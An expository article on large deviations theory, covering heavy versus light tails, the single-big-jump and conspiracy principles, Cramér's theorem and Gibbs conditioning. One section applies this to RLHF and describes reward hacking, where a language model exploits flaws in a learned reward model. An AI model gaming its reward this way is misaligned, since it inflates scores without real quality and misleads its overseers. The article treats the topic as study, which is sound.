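# Many small deviations or one big jump: how sums of random quantities become unusually large

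## Two ways for a sum to be large

Large deviations theory is the branch of probability that studies how improbable rare outcomes are for quantities with many random parts, and how those outcomes most likely arise when they do occur. The simplest such quantity is a sum, such as a year's insurance losses, added up over claims, or an exam mark, added up over questions. When a sum is far above its expected value, nearly all of its terms may be a little high, or one term may be enormous while the rest are ordinary. Which of these happened can't be determined from the total alone, but one is usually far more likely than the other. Which is more likely depends on how fast the probability of a single term being large falls as the size of that term increases.

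*The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, a 2022 textbook by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, introduces the contrast with a class of about fifty students. Their heights add up to more than 310 feet, and their Twitter followers to just over half a million. Both totals are surprisingly large, since the average American man is 5 feet 9 inches tall and the average account in the example has 700 followers. The natural explanation for the heights is that many of the students are tall, bringing the average to a little over six feet, because a few people can't be tall enough to make up the difference. For the followers, fifty ordinary accounts would have about 35,000 in total, and the likeliest source of the other 465,000 or so is one celebrity. The amount by which a sum exceeds its expected value is called the *excess*.

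Earthquake deaths are more like follower counts than heights. Nair and colleagues cite estimates of 320,627 deaths worldwide in 2010 and 22,053 in 2011, both very bad years. One earthquake in Haiti accounted for about 316,000 of the 2010 deaths, and the Tōhoku earthquake in Japan accounted for 20,896 of the 2011 deaths.

### Tails, light and heavy

The basic theory assumes that the terms X1, X2, …, Xn are independent and identically distributed, which means that every term follows the same probability distribution and knowing the value of one gives no information about the others. The *tail* of that distribution is the probability P(X > x) as a function of x, for large x.

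The chance that a single term exceeds 20 depends heavily on the tail of its distribution. For a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), it is about 3 in 10^89. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, whose tail is exp(−x), it is about 2 in a billion. For a Pareto distribution (a common model for wealth and city sizes) with tail 1/x², it is 1 in 400.

Distributions are commonly classified as light-tailed or heavy-tailed by their *moment-generating function*, or MGF, which is the expected value E[exp(tX)] as a function of t. (Its logarithm, written Λ(t), is central to the theory of light tails.) A distribution is *light-tailed* if its MGF is finite for some t > 0, and *heavy-tailed* if its MGF is infinite for every t > 0. The standard Gaussian is light-tailed because its MGF, exp(t²/2), is finite everywhere. The exponential distribution marks the border between the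 two classes. With mean 1, it is still light-tailed, but its MGF is 1/(1 − t) only for t < 1 and is infinite for t ≥ 1. The Pareto distribution is heavy-tailed.

This definition is linked to how fast the tail falls. For any t > 0 and any x, the MGF is at least exp(tx) · P(X > x), because outcomes above x contribute at least that much. If the tail falls more slowly than every exponential, this product grows without limit as x increases, whatever t is, so the MGF is infinite. Conversely, if the tail stays below exp(−μx) for some positive μ, the MGF is finite for every t between 0 and μ. Rearranging the first inequality gives an exponential upper bound on the tail of any variable whose MGF is finite at some t > 0. Cramér's theorem, the main result for sums of light-tailed terms, starts from bounds of this type. They are useless for heavy tails because the MGF is infinite for every t > 0.

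Most heavy-tailed distributions used in practice have a stronger property. A distribution on the non-negative numbers is *subexponential* if the ratio of P(X1 + X2 > x) to 2 · P(X1 > x) tends to 1 as x grows. If p is the small probability that one term exceeds x, then the larger of two terms exceeds x with probability 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², which is almost exactly 2p. So in a subexponential distribution the sum exceeds a high threshold about as often as the larger term alone does. Nair and colleagues note that if the property holds for two terms, it also holds for any number n of terms, with n replacing the factor 2. The Pareto distribution is subexponential, and so is the *stretched exponential*, whose tail falls like exp(−x^α) with α between 0 and 1. This tail is heavier than any exponential but lighter than any power of x, such as the Pareto tail.

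### Two terms that total 20

Suppose two independent terms add up to exactly 20. They could be 10 and 10, 20 and 0, or anything in between. The question is which split is most likely.

Suppose first that the terms are independent and that each has the standard Gaussian density, proportional to exp(−x²/2). The density of a pair (x, y) is the product of the two densities, so it is proportional to exp(−(x²/2 + y²/2)). For the split 10 + 10, the exponent is −(50 + 50) = −100. For the split 20 + 0, it is −(200 + 0) = −200. The density is therefore higher at the even split by a factor of exp(100), which is more than 10^43.

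Now let the density be proportional to exp(−√x) for x ≥ 0, a stretched exponential with α = 1/2. The joint density is proportional to exp(−(√10 + √10)), or about exp(−6.3), for the even split and exp(−√20), or about exp(−4.5), for the lopsided one. This time, putting everything into one term gives the higher density.

The exponential distribution, with cost x, sits exactly between these cases, since every split costs 20.

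| Density proportional to | Cost of 10 + 10 | Cost of 20 + 0 | Chance that the larger term exceeds 15, given a total of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−x²/2) | 100 | 200 | about 1.5 in a trillion |
| exp(−x), x ≥ 0 | 20 | 20 | one half |
| exp(−√x), x ≥ 0 | 6.3 | 4.5 | about two thirds |

The last column takes all possible splits into account instead of comparing just two. Given a total of 20, each Gaussian term lies between 8 and 12 more than 99% of the time. The stretched exponential shows only a mild preference for lopsided splits, because 20 is not a very unusual total here. A term with density proportional to exp(−√x) has mean 6, so two of them total 12 on average. The preference sharpens as the total grows. At a total of 2,000, the density is proportional to exp(−63.2) for the even split and exp(−44.7) for the lopsided one. The ratio of the densities is now more than a hundred million,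 compared with about 6 at a total of 20. Statements about heavy tails typically hold in the limit of very large totals, and at moderate totals they may describe only a tendency.

Suppose two independent terms each have density proportional to e^(−f(x)), so a larger f(x) means a less likely value. The curvature of f determines whether a large sum is more likely to be shared between the terms or concentrated in one. If f is *convex*, each further unit raises it by more than the one before. With f(x) = x²/2, going from 10 to 11 adds 10.5 and going from 19 to 20 adds 19.5, so moving a unit from the larger term to the smaller makes the split more likely, until the two are equal. If f is *concave*, each further unit adds less. With f(x) = √x, the first unit adds 1 and the twentieth adds about 0.11, so a large sum is more likely to come mostly from one term. The Pareto distribution also has a concave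 f, a multiple of log x. With tail 1/x² and a minimum value of 1, the split 19 + 1 has about 146 times the density of 10 + 10.

The *hazard rate* is the density divided by the tail probability, which gives the proportional rate at which the tail falls at a given point. It is constant for the exponential distribution and rises with x for the Gaussian. For a tail of exp(−x^α) with α below 1, it equals α · x^(α−1), which falls towards zero as x grows.

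The same comparison applies to more than two terms. Frisch and Sornette, in *Extreme deviations and applications*, study sums of n independent terms with density exp(−f(x)). In the regime they describe, a very large total s comes mostly from terms that are all close to s/n, and the tail of the sum behaves like exp(−n · f(s/n)). For standard Gaussian terms, f(x) is x²/2 plus a constant, and n · (s/n)²/2 equals s²/(2n), which matches the exponent in the density of their sum. The comparison reverses when f is concave. If f(x) = √x, for example, n equal terms contribute n · √(s/n) = √(ns) to the negative exponent, while a single jump contributes only √s and is therefore more likely.

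That last comparison is too crude when there are many terms. The terms that do not jump are unlikely to all be zero. They fluctuate around their ordinary values, and can do so in a great many ways. For stretched exponentials, the outcome therefore depends on how large the excess is relative to n. The difference in curvature still appears in the limit theorems. *Large deviations for sums of multivariate stretched-exponential random variables* (2026) contrasts the rate functions of the two cases, which give the exponent in the probability of each possible average. The rate function is convex for light tails and concave for stretched exponentials in one dimension.

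### Conspiracy and catastrophe

Nair and colleagues call it the *conspiracy principle* when many moderately large terms combine to make the sum large, and the *catastrophe principle* when one term does so almost alone. They define both using the probability that the largest of n non-negative terms exceeds a threshold x, given that their sum does. If this probability tends to 1 as x grows, the catastrophe principle holds, which is equivalent to the distribution being subexponential. If it tends to 0, the conspiracy principle holds. The fuller statement for heavy tails, that one term supplies nearly all of the excess, is called the single-big-jump principle.

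The word "conspiracy" is a little misleading, because the terms do not coordinate. The textbook suggests that the basketball and volleyball teams may be taking the class, but heights with a common cause like that would not be independent, and the principle does not require a common cause. When the sum of independent heights is very large, most of the heights will be somewhat high, because that is the most likely way to reach the total.

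The formal conspiracy principle is also weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't require the terms to share a large total equally. Two exponential terms with mean 1 satisfy it. Their sum exceeds x with probability (1 + x) · exp(−x), and the larger term exceeds x with probability close to 2 · exp(−x). The ratio of the second probability to the first is about 2/(1 + x), which goes to zero as x grows and is already below 10% at x = 20. Yet the table shows that two such terms with a total of 20 have no tendency to share it equally. Nair and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which neither term supplies appreciably more than half, for tails of the form exp(−x^α) with α above 1. They illustrate the difference with two terms from this family, the Weibull distributions, each with mean 1 and with a total of 10. The density of the first term peaks in the middle of the range when α = 2 and is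 concentrated near the two ends when α = 0.5. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, repeats the comparison for twenty terms that total 200, where equal sharing would give each term 10.

The principles also don't correspond exactly to light and heavy tails. Some heavy-tailed distributions are not subexponential, though Nair and colleagues regard them as rather pathological. Their light-tailed counterexample is easier to build. It is the smaller of an exponential and an independent Pareto variable. Its tail is the product of the two tails, so it falls at least as fast as the exponential and the MGF is finite for some t > 0. But the negative logarithm of the tail is a straight line plus a multiple of log x, which makes it slightly concave, and the conspiracy principle fails. This curvature can therefore matter even when the tail is light, and the exact criterion must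 be stated carefully.

Rhee's *On Heavy-Tailed Rare Event Analysis* considers an insurer whose reinsurance caps its loss on any single claim at b. The cap greatly reduces the risk of ruin if claims are heavy-tailed, but makes no difference if they are light-tailed, because ruin would then come from many moderate claims anyway. With heavy-tailed claims and a cap, losses can reach a level a only through several large claims, and the most likely number is a/b, rounded up. A heavy-tailed sum can therefore need more than one jump to become unusually large when something rules out a single jump of sufficient size.

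### Sums that a training process pushes upwards

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains language models to score well on a reward learned from human judgements. Developers start with a pre-trained model, fit a second model (the reward model) to people's ratings or comparisons of outputs, and then adjust the language model so its outputs receive a higher reward.

The learned reward only approximates what the developers want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the statistical difficulty as maximizing an estimated reward when the real target is an unknown utility. The reward model may give high scores to repetitive, overlong or stylistically exaggerated answers that people rate poorly. This failure, in which optimization raises the score without a matching rise in quality, is called *reward hacking*.

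In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the *proxy reward* U, the score that training optimizes, as the sum U = V + X. V is the *true value*, the quality that people want, and X is the *error*, U − V. (*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses V − U instead and calls it the proxy gap.) Strictly speaking, a reward model that reads texts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, so its error has a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

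RLHF usually penalizes the model for moving away from the base model. The *KL divergence* measures, in nats, how far one distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)), with the natural logarithm, and it is zero when the two are identical. If a base model gives a certain answer once in a thousand attempts and the trained model always gives it, the trained model's divergence from the base model is log 1,000, about 6.9 nats. Training with a KL penalty maximizes the expected proxy reward minus β times this divergence, where β > 0 sets the penalty's strength. The hope is that a model that stays close to its starting point will keep producing the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

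Training of this kind selects for outputs with unusually high U. Because U is the sum of V and X, and often of many separately scored features as well, a high score may come from small improvements in many contributions or from one exploited flaw that supplies nearly all of the excess. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some support for the second possibility, reporting that under several reward designs, outputs that hacked the reward accounted for a disproportionate share of the gains in proxy reward.

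## Cramér's theorem and the rate function

When terms are light-tailed, the probability that their average exceeds its expected value by a fixed amount falls exponentially as the number of terms grows. Harald Cramér, a Swedish mathematician who worked on insurance all his life, proved the first theorem of this kind. His article appeared in French in 1938, and Hugo Touchette translated it in 2018 as *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*. Cramér wanted to know how large an error an insurer makes by treating the total of n claims as Gaussian. The central limit theorem justifies this approximation when the total exceeds its expected value by an amount of order √n. Cramér asked about excesses proportional to n, such as a year in which the average claim is twice its expected value. Neither the central limit theorem nor the law of large numbers gives the rate at which the probability of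 such a year goes to zero as n grows. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) uses this gap to introduce Cramér's theorem.

Write S for the sum X1 + … + Xn, μ for the mean of one term, and take any x above μ. In its modern form, the theorem is

P(S/n ≥ x) = exp(−n · I(x) + o(n)), where I(x) = sup over t of (tx − Λ(t)).

The supremum (sup) is the highest value that tx − Λ(t) reaches or approaches as t varies. I is called the *rate function*, and it is obtained from Λ by the *Legendre transform*. The term o(n) stands for anything that becomes negligible relative to n as n grows. Burenev, Cloete and colleagues (2025), in *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics*, make this precise by taking logarithms to show that −(1/n) · log P(S/n ≥ x) tends to I(x). Two probabilities that differ by a factor of √n, or even exp(√n), give the same limit.

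One half of the proof shows that the probability is at most exp(−n · I(x)), and the other half shows that it can't be much smaller.

### The upper bound

The exponential bound on the tail of a single term, which is a case of Markov's inequality, applies to the sum as well. For t > 0,

P(S ≥ nx) ≤ exp(−tnx) · E[exp(tS)].

Because the terms are independent and identically distributed, E[exp(tS)] = E[exp(tX)]ⁿ = exp(nΛ(t)), and the bound becomes exp(−n · (tx − Λ(t))). It holds for every t > 0 and every n, so choosing the t that makes it smallest gives exp(−n · I(x)). Negative values of t can't improve on this, because Λ(t) is at least tμ, so tx − Λ(t) is at most t(x − μ), which is negative when t is, while t = 0 gives zero.

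Exponential terms with mean 1 show how much the choice of t matters. For them, Λ(t) = −ln(1 − t) when t < 1. With 50 terms and x = 2, setting t = 0.25 gives a bound of about 2.5 × 10^−5, and t = 0.75 gives only 0.0034. Setting the derivative of tx + ln(1 − t) to zero gives t = 1 − 1/x, which is 0.5 here, and the bound falls to 2.2 × 10^−7. Substituting this t back in gives the rate function

I(x) = x − 1 − ln x.

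### The lower bound

Markov's inequality gives only an upper bound, and the true probability could be far below it. To rule this out, Cramér used *exponential tilting*, a technique the actuary Fredrik Esscher had introduced in 1932. Tilting by t multiplies the density p(y) of a single term by exp(ty), then divides by E[exp(tX)] so that the total probability is still 1. The new density is p(y) · exp(ty − Λ(t)). When t is positive, it gives more weight to large values.

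Tilting an exponential distribution with mean 1 by t = 0.5 changes its density from exp(−y) to ½ exp(−y/2), which is the exponential density with mean 2. Tilting a Gaussian by t shifts its mean by σ²t and leaves its variance σ² unchanged.

The mean of the tilted law is E[X · exp(tX)]/E[exp(tX)], which is Λ'(t), the derivative of Λ(t) = log E[exp(tX)]. The proof uses the t for which Λ'(t) = x, so that an average of x, which was rare under the original law, is typical under the tilted one. The upper bound uses the same t, because tx − Λ(t) is largest where its derivative x − Λ'(t) is zero, so the two bounds agree.

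The remaining step is to return to the original law:

1. Draw all n terms from the tilted law with mean x. By the central limit theorem, S lies between nx and n(x + ε) with probability close to one half when n is large, however small ε is.
2. The original density of any particular set of values is its tilted density multiplied by exp(−tS + nΛ(t)), because each term contributes a factor exp(−tX + Λ(t)).
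3. For sums in that interval, this factor is at least exp(−n · (tx − Λ(t) + tε)), or exp(−n · (I(x) + tε)).
4. The original probability that S ≥ nx is therefore at least about one half of exp(−n · (I(x) + tε)). After taking logarithms and dividing by n, the factor of one half disappears as n grows, and ε can then shrink to zero.

The exponent per term from changing back to the original law, I(x), is the KL divergence of the tilted law from the original one, in nats. For one term, the logarithm of the tilted density over the original density is tX − Λ(t), and its mean under the tilted law is tx − Λ(t), which is I(x). *Large deviations* (Varadhan, 2008) describes lower bounds of this type as the "entropy cost" of making a distribution concentrate in the wrong place. The minimum over all ways of doing so gives the actual rate.

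Among all laws with mean x, the tilted law has the smallest divergence from the original law. The divergence of any other law Q with mean x equals I(x) plus Q's divergence from the tilted law, which can't be negative. For example, adding 1 to every value of exponential terms with mean 1 raises their mean to 2 and gives a divergence of 1 nat per term. The tilted law reaches the same mean by stretching the distribution to twice its width, and its divergence is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.307 nats per term.

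The equation Λ'(t) = x sometimes has no solution, even for light tails. Take the smaller of an exponential variable with mean 1 and an independent Pareto variable with tail 1/x³ and minimum value 1. Its mean is about 0.74. Its MGF is 2.5 at t = 1 and infinite beyond that, and tilting by t = 1 raises the mean only to 1.2. For x above 1.2, the supremum is at the edge, t = 1, and the rate function continues as the straight line x − ln 2.5. Cramér's original theorem excluded averages beyond such a limit. *Large deviations*, a set of lecture notes on advanced probability, covers them by first requiring every term to lie between −K and K. A suitable tilt then exists once K is large enough, and the general result follows as K grows. *A short proof of Cramér's theorem in R* (Cerf and Petit, 2010) proves the same result differently, with no condition on the tails.

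### The shape of the rate function

For a fixed t, tx − Λ(t) is a straight line in x. The rate function is the upper envelope of these lines, so it is convex. Cerf and Petit's proof also shows convexity without using the MGF. If the first half of the terms averages at least x and the second half at least y, then all the terms together average at least (x + y)/2. The probability that the overall average is at least (x + y)/2 is therefore at least the product of the probabilities for the two halves. In terms of rates, I((x + y)/2) is at most the average of I(x) and I(y). At the exponential scale, splitting the excess equally between the two halves is therefore at least as likely as splitting it unequally.

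The slope of I at x is the t that solves Λ'(t) = x. The slope of Λ' is the variance of the tilted law, which is positive, so a higher average always needs a larger t. At x = μ no tilt is needed, and both I and its slope are zero. Near the mean, I(x) is approximately (x − μ)²/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of one term.

For Gaussian terms, that parabola is the whole rate function. Λ(t) is μt + σ²t²/2, the maximizing t is (x − μ)/σ², and substitution gives I(x) = (x − μ)²/(2σ²) for every x. For exponential terms with mean 1, the rate function x − 1 − ln x is close to the parabola (x − 1)²/2 near the mean but rises more slowly above it. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (Touchette, 2008) uses these two cases to explain the word "large" in the theory's name. Small fluctuations of an average of exponential terms are Gaussian, but the probability of large upward ones falls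 exponentially in x because I(x) becomes nearly a straight line.

The rate function for coin tosses has a third shape. If heads has probability p, the rate for a fraction s of heads is s · ln(s/p) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)). For a fair coin and s = 1 this equals ln 2, which matches the exact probability 2^−n that all n tosses are heads. The rate is infinite above s = 1 because there can't be more heads than tosses.

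### Fifty exponential terms

For 50 exponential terms with mean 1, I(2) is about 0.307, and exp(−50 · I(2)) is about 2.2 × 10^−7. The exact probability that the terms average at least 2 is about 1.2 × 10^−8, which is smaller by a factor of 18. The theorem allows this difference because it gives the exponent only up to an o(n) term.

The factor comes from a loss in the lower-bound argument, which treated every sum in the interval as if it were at the far end. Without that simplification, the probability equals exp(−n · I(x)) multiplied by the tilted-law average of exp(−t(S − nx)), counting only sums of at least nx. Under the tilted law, S is approximately Gaussian with mean nx and standard deviation σ(t)√n, where σ(t) is the standard deviation of one tilted term. Its density just above nx is close to 1/(σ(t)√(2πn)). The weight exp(−t(S − nx)) restricts the average to sums that overshoot nx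 by a few multiples of 1/t, and its integral over all overshoots is 1/t. The result is

P(S/n ≥ x) ≈ exp(−n · I(x)) / (t · σ(t) · √(2πn)).

The denominator is usually named after Bahadur and Rao, whose *On deviations of the sample mean* (1960) treats this problem. Cramér's 1938 article already contains the same factor for distributions that have a density, at least in part. In the example, t = 0.5 and σ(t) = 2, so the denominator is √(100π), about 17.7, and the estimate falls to 1.2 × 10^−8.

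| Number of terms | Exact probability of averaging at least 2 | exp(−n · I(2)) | With the Bahadur–Rao factor | −(1/n) · log of the exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0050 | 0.046 | 0.0059 | 0.530 |
| 50 | 1.18 × 10^−8 | 2.17 × 10^−7 | 1.23 × 10^−8 | 0.365 |
| 500 | 4.14 × 10^−69 | 2.33 × 10^−67 | 4.16 × 10^−69 | 0.315 |

The bare exponential overestimates the probability by a factor that grows with n, from about 9 with 10 terms to about 56 with 500. The last column still approaches I(2) = 0.307, as the theorem requires, because this factor grows like √n and its logarithm is small compared with n. The corrected estimate is off by 17%, 4% and 0.4% in the three rows, which matches the relative error of order 1/n that *Sharp large deviation probabilities for sums of independent bounded random variables* (2012) gives for the Bahadur–Rao formula.

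Rates are more reliable for comparing the probabilities of rare events than for estimating a single probability, because much of the missing prefactor cancels in a ratio. For example, raising the required average from 2 to 2.1 divides the bare estimate for 50 terms by about 13 and the corrected one by about 14. If two ways of reaching a total have different rates, the one with the lower rate eventually becomes more likely, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of terms, whatever the prefactors are. If the rates are equal, the prefactors determine which is more likely.

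Using the wrong rate causes a much larger error than omitting the prefactor. The Gaussian approximation with the same mean and variance has a rate of 0.5 at x = 2 and gives a probability of about 7.7 × 10^−13 for the 50 terms, which is about 15,000 times too small. Cramér noted that, in general, when the excess is proportional to n, the logarithms of the true and Gaussian probabilities differ by a constant factor that usually isn't 1 and is about 0.61 in this example.

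With the right rate function and a simple normalizing factor, Cramér's theorem can be accurate even for modest n. In *Subleading-order theory for condensation transitions in large deviations of sums*, Smith (2025) computed the exact distribution of a sum of 31 terms, each with density proportional to exp(−x^1.5), and found very good agreement with the theorem far into the tail.

### Zero rate for heavy tails

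For heavy-tailed terms, Λ(t) is infinite for every t > 0, so tx − Λ(t) is minus infinity there. Negative values of t still give a negative number when x is above the mean. The supremum is the value at t = 0, and

I(x) = 0 for every x above μ.

Both halves of the proof fail in their original form. Markov's inequality gives only the trivial bound P(S ≥ nx) ≤ 1, and tilting is impossible because the tilted density's normalizing constant is infinite. The theorem remains true, since Cerf and Petit's version has no moment condition, but it now implies that (1/n) · log P(S/n ≥ x) tends to zero, which means the probability falls more slowly than any exponential in n.

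Probabilities with rate zero can decay at very different speeds. Both 1/n and exp(−√n) have rate zero, but at n = 10,000 the first is one in ten thousand and the second is about 4 × 10^−44. For Pareto terms the probability decays as a power of n, and for stretched exponentials it decays faster than a power but slower than an exponential. Deriving either result requires a different argument, based on a single large term.

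Ferré (2022), in *A subexponential version of Cramér's theorem*, shows that a change of scale can easily cross this boundary. He raises the size of a Gaussian variable to a power p and keeps its sign. For p up to 2, which includes squared noise, the result has a finite MGF for some t > 0, and Cramér's theorem gives a positive rate for the average. For any p above 2, such as cubed noise, the tail is a stretched exponential and the rate is zero.

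The failure can also be one-sided. If the terms are non-negative, E[exp(tX)] is finite for every negative t, however heavy the upper tail is, and the lower-tail version of the theorem gives a positive rate for averages below the mean. Smith notes this for one-sided stretched exponentials. One large term can make the average of fifty Pareto terms very high, but an unusually low average requires many low terms, because no term can fall below the distribution's minimum.

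Capping the terms restores a positive rate, because a bounded variable has a finite MGF for every t, but the rate may be too small to be useful. Suppose the terms are Pareto with tail 1/x² and minimum value 1, so that the mean is 2, and any value above a cap is replaced with the cap. The rate for an average of 4 is about 0.073 with a cap of 100, 0.012 with a cap of 1,000 and 0.0017 with a cap of 10,000. For 50 terms and a cap of 1,000, the upper bound exp(−n · I(4)) is about 0.54, although the actual probability is below 1%. It takes several hundred terms for the bound to fall below 1%, and more than 2,500 with a cap of 10,000. A reward model's error is also bounded, but its finite MGF doesn't guarantee that Cramér's theorem gives a useful estimate.

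## The Gibbs conditioning principle

Cramér's theorem gives the probability that the average of many light-tailed terms is unusually high, but it doesn't describe the terms themselves when that happens. An insurer might know only that the average claim this year was twice its expected value, and want the distribution of a single claim. Under the *Gibbs conditioning principle*, the distribution of one term, given that the average is a, approaches the tilted law with mean a as the number of terms n grows. Any fixed number of terms behave like independent draws from that law when n is large. The proof of Cramér's theorem uses the same kind of tilting to obtain a lower bound.

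*A Gibbs Conditional theorem under extreme deviation* (Biret, Broniatowski and Cao, 2016) states the principle both for an average of exactly a and for an average above a. The limit is the same in both cases because a sum conditioned to exceed na usually does so by only a few multiples of 1/t, where t is the tilt, and this excess adds about 1/(tn) to the average.

The principle, named after the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs, comes from statistical mechanics. The molecules of a gas share a fixed total energy, and physicists want the distribution of one molecule's velocity. *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability* (Van Campenhout and Cover, 1981) gives an example in which the velocities are initially uniform over a cube. Fixing the average squared speed makes each velocity approximately Gaussian, cut off at the faces of the cube.

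### The density of one term

Let p be the density of a single term and pₙ the density of the sum S of n terms. If X1 = y and S = na, the other n − 1 terms must add up to na − y. The density of X1 at y, given S = na, is therefore

p(y) · pₙ₋₁(na − y) / pₙ(na).

Both densities in the fraction are at points far from the mean, where the central limit theorem is unreliable. Van Campenhout and Cover avoid this difficulty by tilting first. Tilting every term by t multiplies the joint density of any n values by exp(tS − nΛ(t)). This factor depends only on the sum, so it is the same for every set of values with sum na, and it cancels in the conditional density. Given their sum, the tilted terms have exactly the same distribution as the original ones. The rest of the argument uses the t for which the tilted mean is a:

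1. Replace p, pₙ₋₁ and pₙ in the formula with their tilted versions, which leaves its value unchanged.
2. The expected value of the tilted sum is now na, and na − y differs from the expected sum of n − 1 tilted terms only by y − a. Both points are near the centre of their distributions, where the version of the central limit theorem for densities applies.
3. Let s be the standard deviation of one tilted term. The fraction is then approximately √(n/(n − 1)) · exp(−(y − a)²/(2(n − 1)s²)).
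4. For any fixed y, this tends to 1 as n grows, which leaves the tilted density at y.

Broniatowski and Cao (2018), in *Light tails*, use a more precise expansion that includes the skewness of the tilted law. Collecting everything of order 1/n gives the first correction to the principle. The tilted density at y is multiplied by approximately

1 + (1/n) · [1/2 − (y − a)²/(2s²) + κ(y − a)/(2s⁴)],

where κ is the third central moment of the tilted law. The squared term lowers the density far from a, because the other terms would have to compensate for an extreme value of y.

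Conditioning on an exact sum also requires some regularity. Van Campenhout and Cover consider terms whose only possible values are 0, π and 5. Because π is irrational, n such terms can average exactly π only if they all equal π, whatever the probabilities of the three values. Their theorem excludes this case by requiring the terms to have a density or take values on an evenly spaced grid.

### Gaussian and exponential terms

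For Gaussian terms with mean 0 and variance 1, the tilted law with mean a is Gaussian with variance 1. Given that the n terms average a, the exact distribution of each term also has mean a, but its variance is 1 − 1/n. Each term's distribution therefore shifts by a and stays about as spread out as before. If the average is 1, about 16% of the terms are still negative.

Exponential terms with mean 1, conditioned to average 2, become exponential with mean 2 in the limit of many terms. For n terms with a total of na, the exact probability that a particular term exceeds y is (1 − y/(na))^(n−1). With 100 terms and a total of 200, the probability that a particular term exceeds 10 is 0.62%. The exponential law with mean 2 gives 0.67%, and without the condition the probability would be 0.0045%. With 10 terms and a total of 20, the exact probability is 0.20%, so the limit is a poor approximation for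 large values when there are few terms.

Tilting stretches the exponential distribution rather than shifting it, so the largest values increase the most. About 39% of the terms are still below their original mean of 1, compared with 63% before conditioning. In a large sample, the largest tenth of the terms make up about 33% of the total, with or without the condition.

For n independent exponential terms with mean 1, the largest term's expected share of the total is exactly H(n)/n, where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The expected value of the largest term is H(n). If the terms are the lifetimes of n light bulbs, the first failure comes after 1/n on average, the next after a further 1/(n − 1), and so on until the last bulb, which lasts another 1 on average. The joint density of the terms depends only on their sum, so all ways of dividing a given total are equally likely, and the terms' shares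 are independent of the total. H(n) is therefore the expected largest share multiplied by the expected total, n.

For 100 terms, H(100) is about 5.19, so the largest term makes up about 5.2% of the total on average, about five times an equal share. The probability that it makes up more than half is about 1.6 × 10^−28. Both figures are the same whether the total is 100, 200 or 10,000, so even a very high total almost never comes from one dominant term.

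Gaussian terms become more equal, relative to their average, as the average rises. The largest of 100 exceeds the average by about 2.5, whatever the average is, so its expected share of the total falls from 3.5% when the average is 1 to 2.3% when it is 2 and about 1.25% when it is 10. Broniatowski and Cao describe a general result for terms with sufficiently regular tails lighter than exponential. If the required average goes to infinity with n, fast enough in relation to the tail, then with probability tending to 1 the distances of all n terms from the average are small compared with the average itself. At a fixed average, the terms have the same distribution but their values can differ greatly, so the Gibbs conditioning principle does not imply that they are nearly equal.

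### The closest law with the required mean

The tilted law also has the smallest KL divergence from the original law among all laws with mean a, as noted for Cramér's theorem. This gives a second way to understand and prove the principle.

Van Campenhout and Cover begin with values that are equally likely, like the faces of a die. If a fair die averages 4.5 over many rolls, the tilted law gives faces 1 to 6 probabilities of about 5.4%, 7.9%, 11.4%, 16.5%, 24.0% and 34.7%. Each probability is about 1.45 times the previous one. The divergence of this law from that of a fair die is 0.178 nats. A die that never shows 1 or 2 and shows each of the other faces a quarter of the time also averages 4.5, but its divergence is 0.405 nats.

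For a fair die, the law with the smaller divergence can arise in more ways. Every sequence of 100 rolls has the same probability, so the most likely counts with a total of 450 are those that the most sequences produce. Counts of 5, 8, 11, 18, 24 and 34 for the faces 1 to 6 give this total and are close to those expected under the tilted probabilities. They arise in about 250 million times as many sequences as 25 each of threes, fours, fives and sixes. Vasicek (1980), in *A Conditional Law of Large Numbers*, proved for terms with finitely many possible values that the frequencies in the whole sample converge to the law with the smallest divergence.

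Csiszár's *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984) extended the result to conditions that require the sample's distribution to lie in a given convex set. Requiring a minimum average is one such condition. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (Yu, 2022) gives a short version of the proof. Let P be the original law of one term, Q* the tilted law with mean a, and Qₙ the law of X1 given that S/n ≥ a. Write D(Q‖P) for the KL divergence of Q from P.

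1. The joint law of all n terms, given S/n ≥ a, has a divergence of −log P(S/n ≥ a) from the original joint law. This is at least the sum of the divergences of the individual terms, so −(1/n) · log P(S/n ≥ a) is at least D(Qₙ‖P).
2. The mean of Qₙ is at least a, and for any such law, D(Qₙ‖P) is at least I(a) + D(Qₙ‖Q*).
3. Therefore D(Qₙ‖Q*) is at most −(1/n) · log P(S/n ≥ a) − I(a), which tends to zero by Cramér's theorem.

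The last inequality holds for every n, so it also bounds the error for a finite number of terms. For exponential terms with mean 1, conditioned to average at least 2, the divergence of one term's conditional distribution from the exponential distribution with mean 2 is at most 0.058 nats with 50 terms and 0.008 nats with 500.

### How many terms the approximation covers

The same proof gives a bound for several terms at once. The divergence between the joint law of all 50 exponential terms and that of 50 independent tilted draws is at most 2.9 nats. With 500 terms the bound is 4.0 nats, since it grows only like half the logarithm of n. A block of k terms can account for only about a fraction k/n of this divergence, so the approximation still works if k grows slowly enough with n.

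Diaconis and Freedman (1988), in *Conditional limit theorems for exponential families and finite versions of de Finetti's theorem*, studied how large k can be. *A Maxwell principle for generalized Orlicz balls* (2020) quotes their explicit bound for n standard Gaussian terms whose squares add up to n. The absolute difference between the joint density of k of these terms and that of k independent standard Gaussians integrates to at most 2(k + 3)/(n − k − 3). For k = 10 and n = 1,000, the bound is about 0.026. They also gave an explicit bound for exponential terms with a fixed sum.

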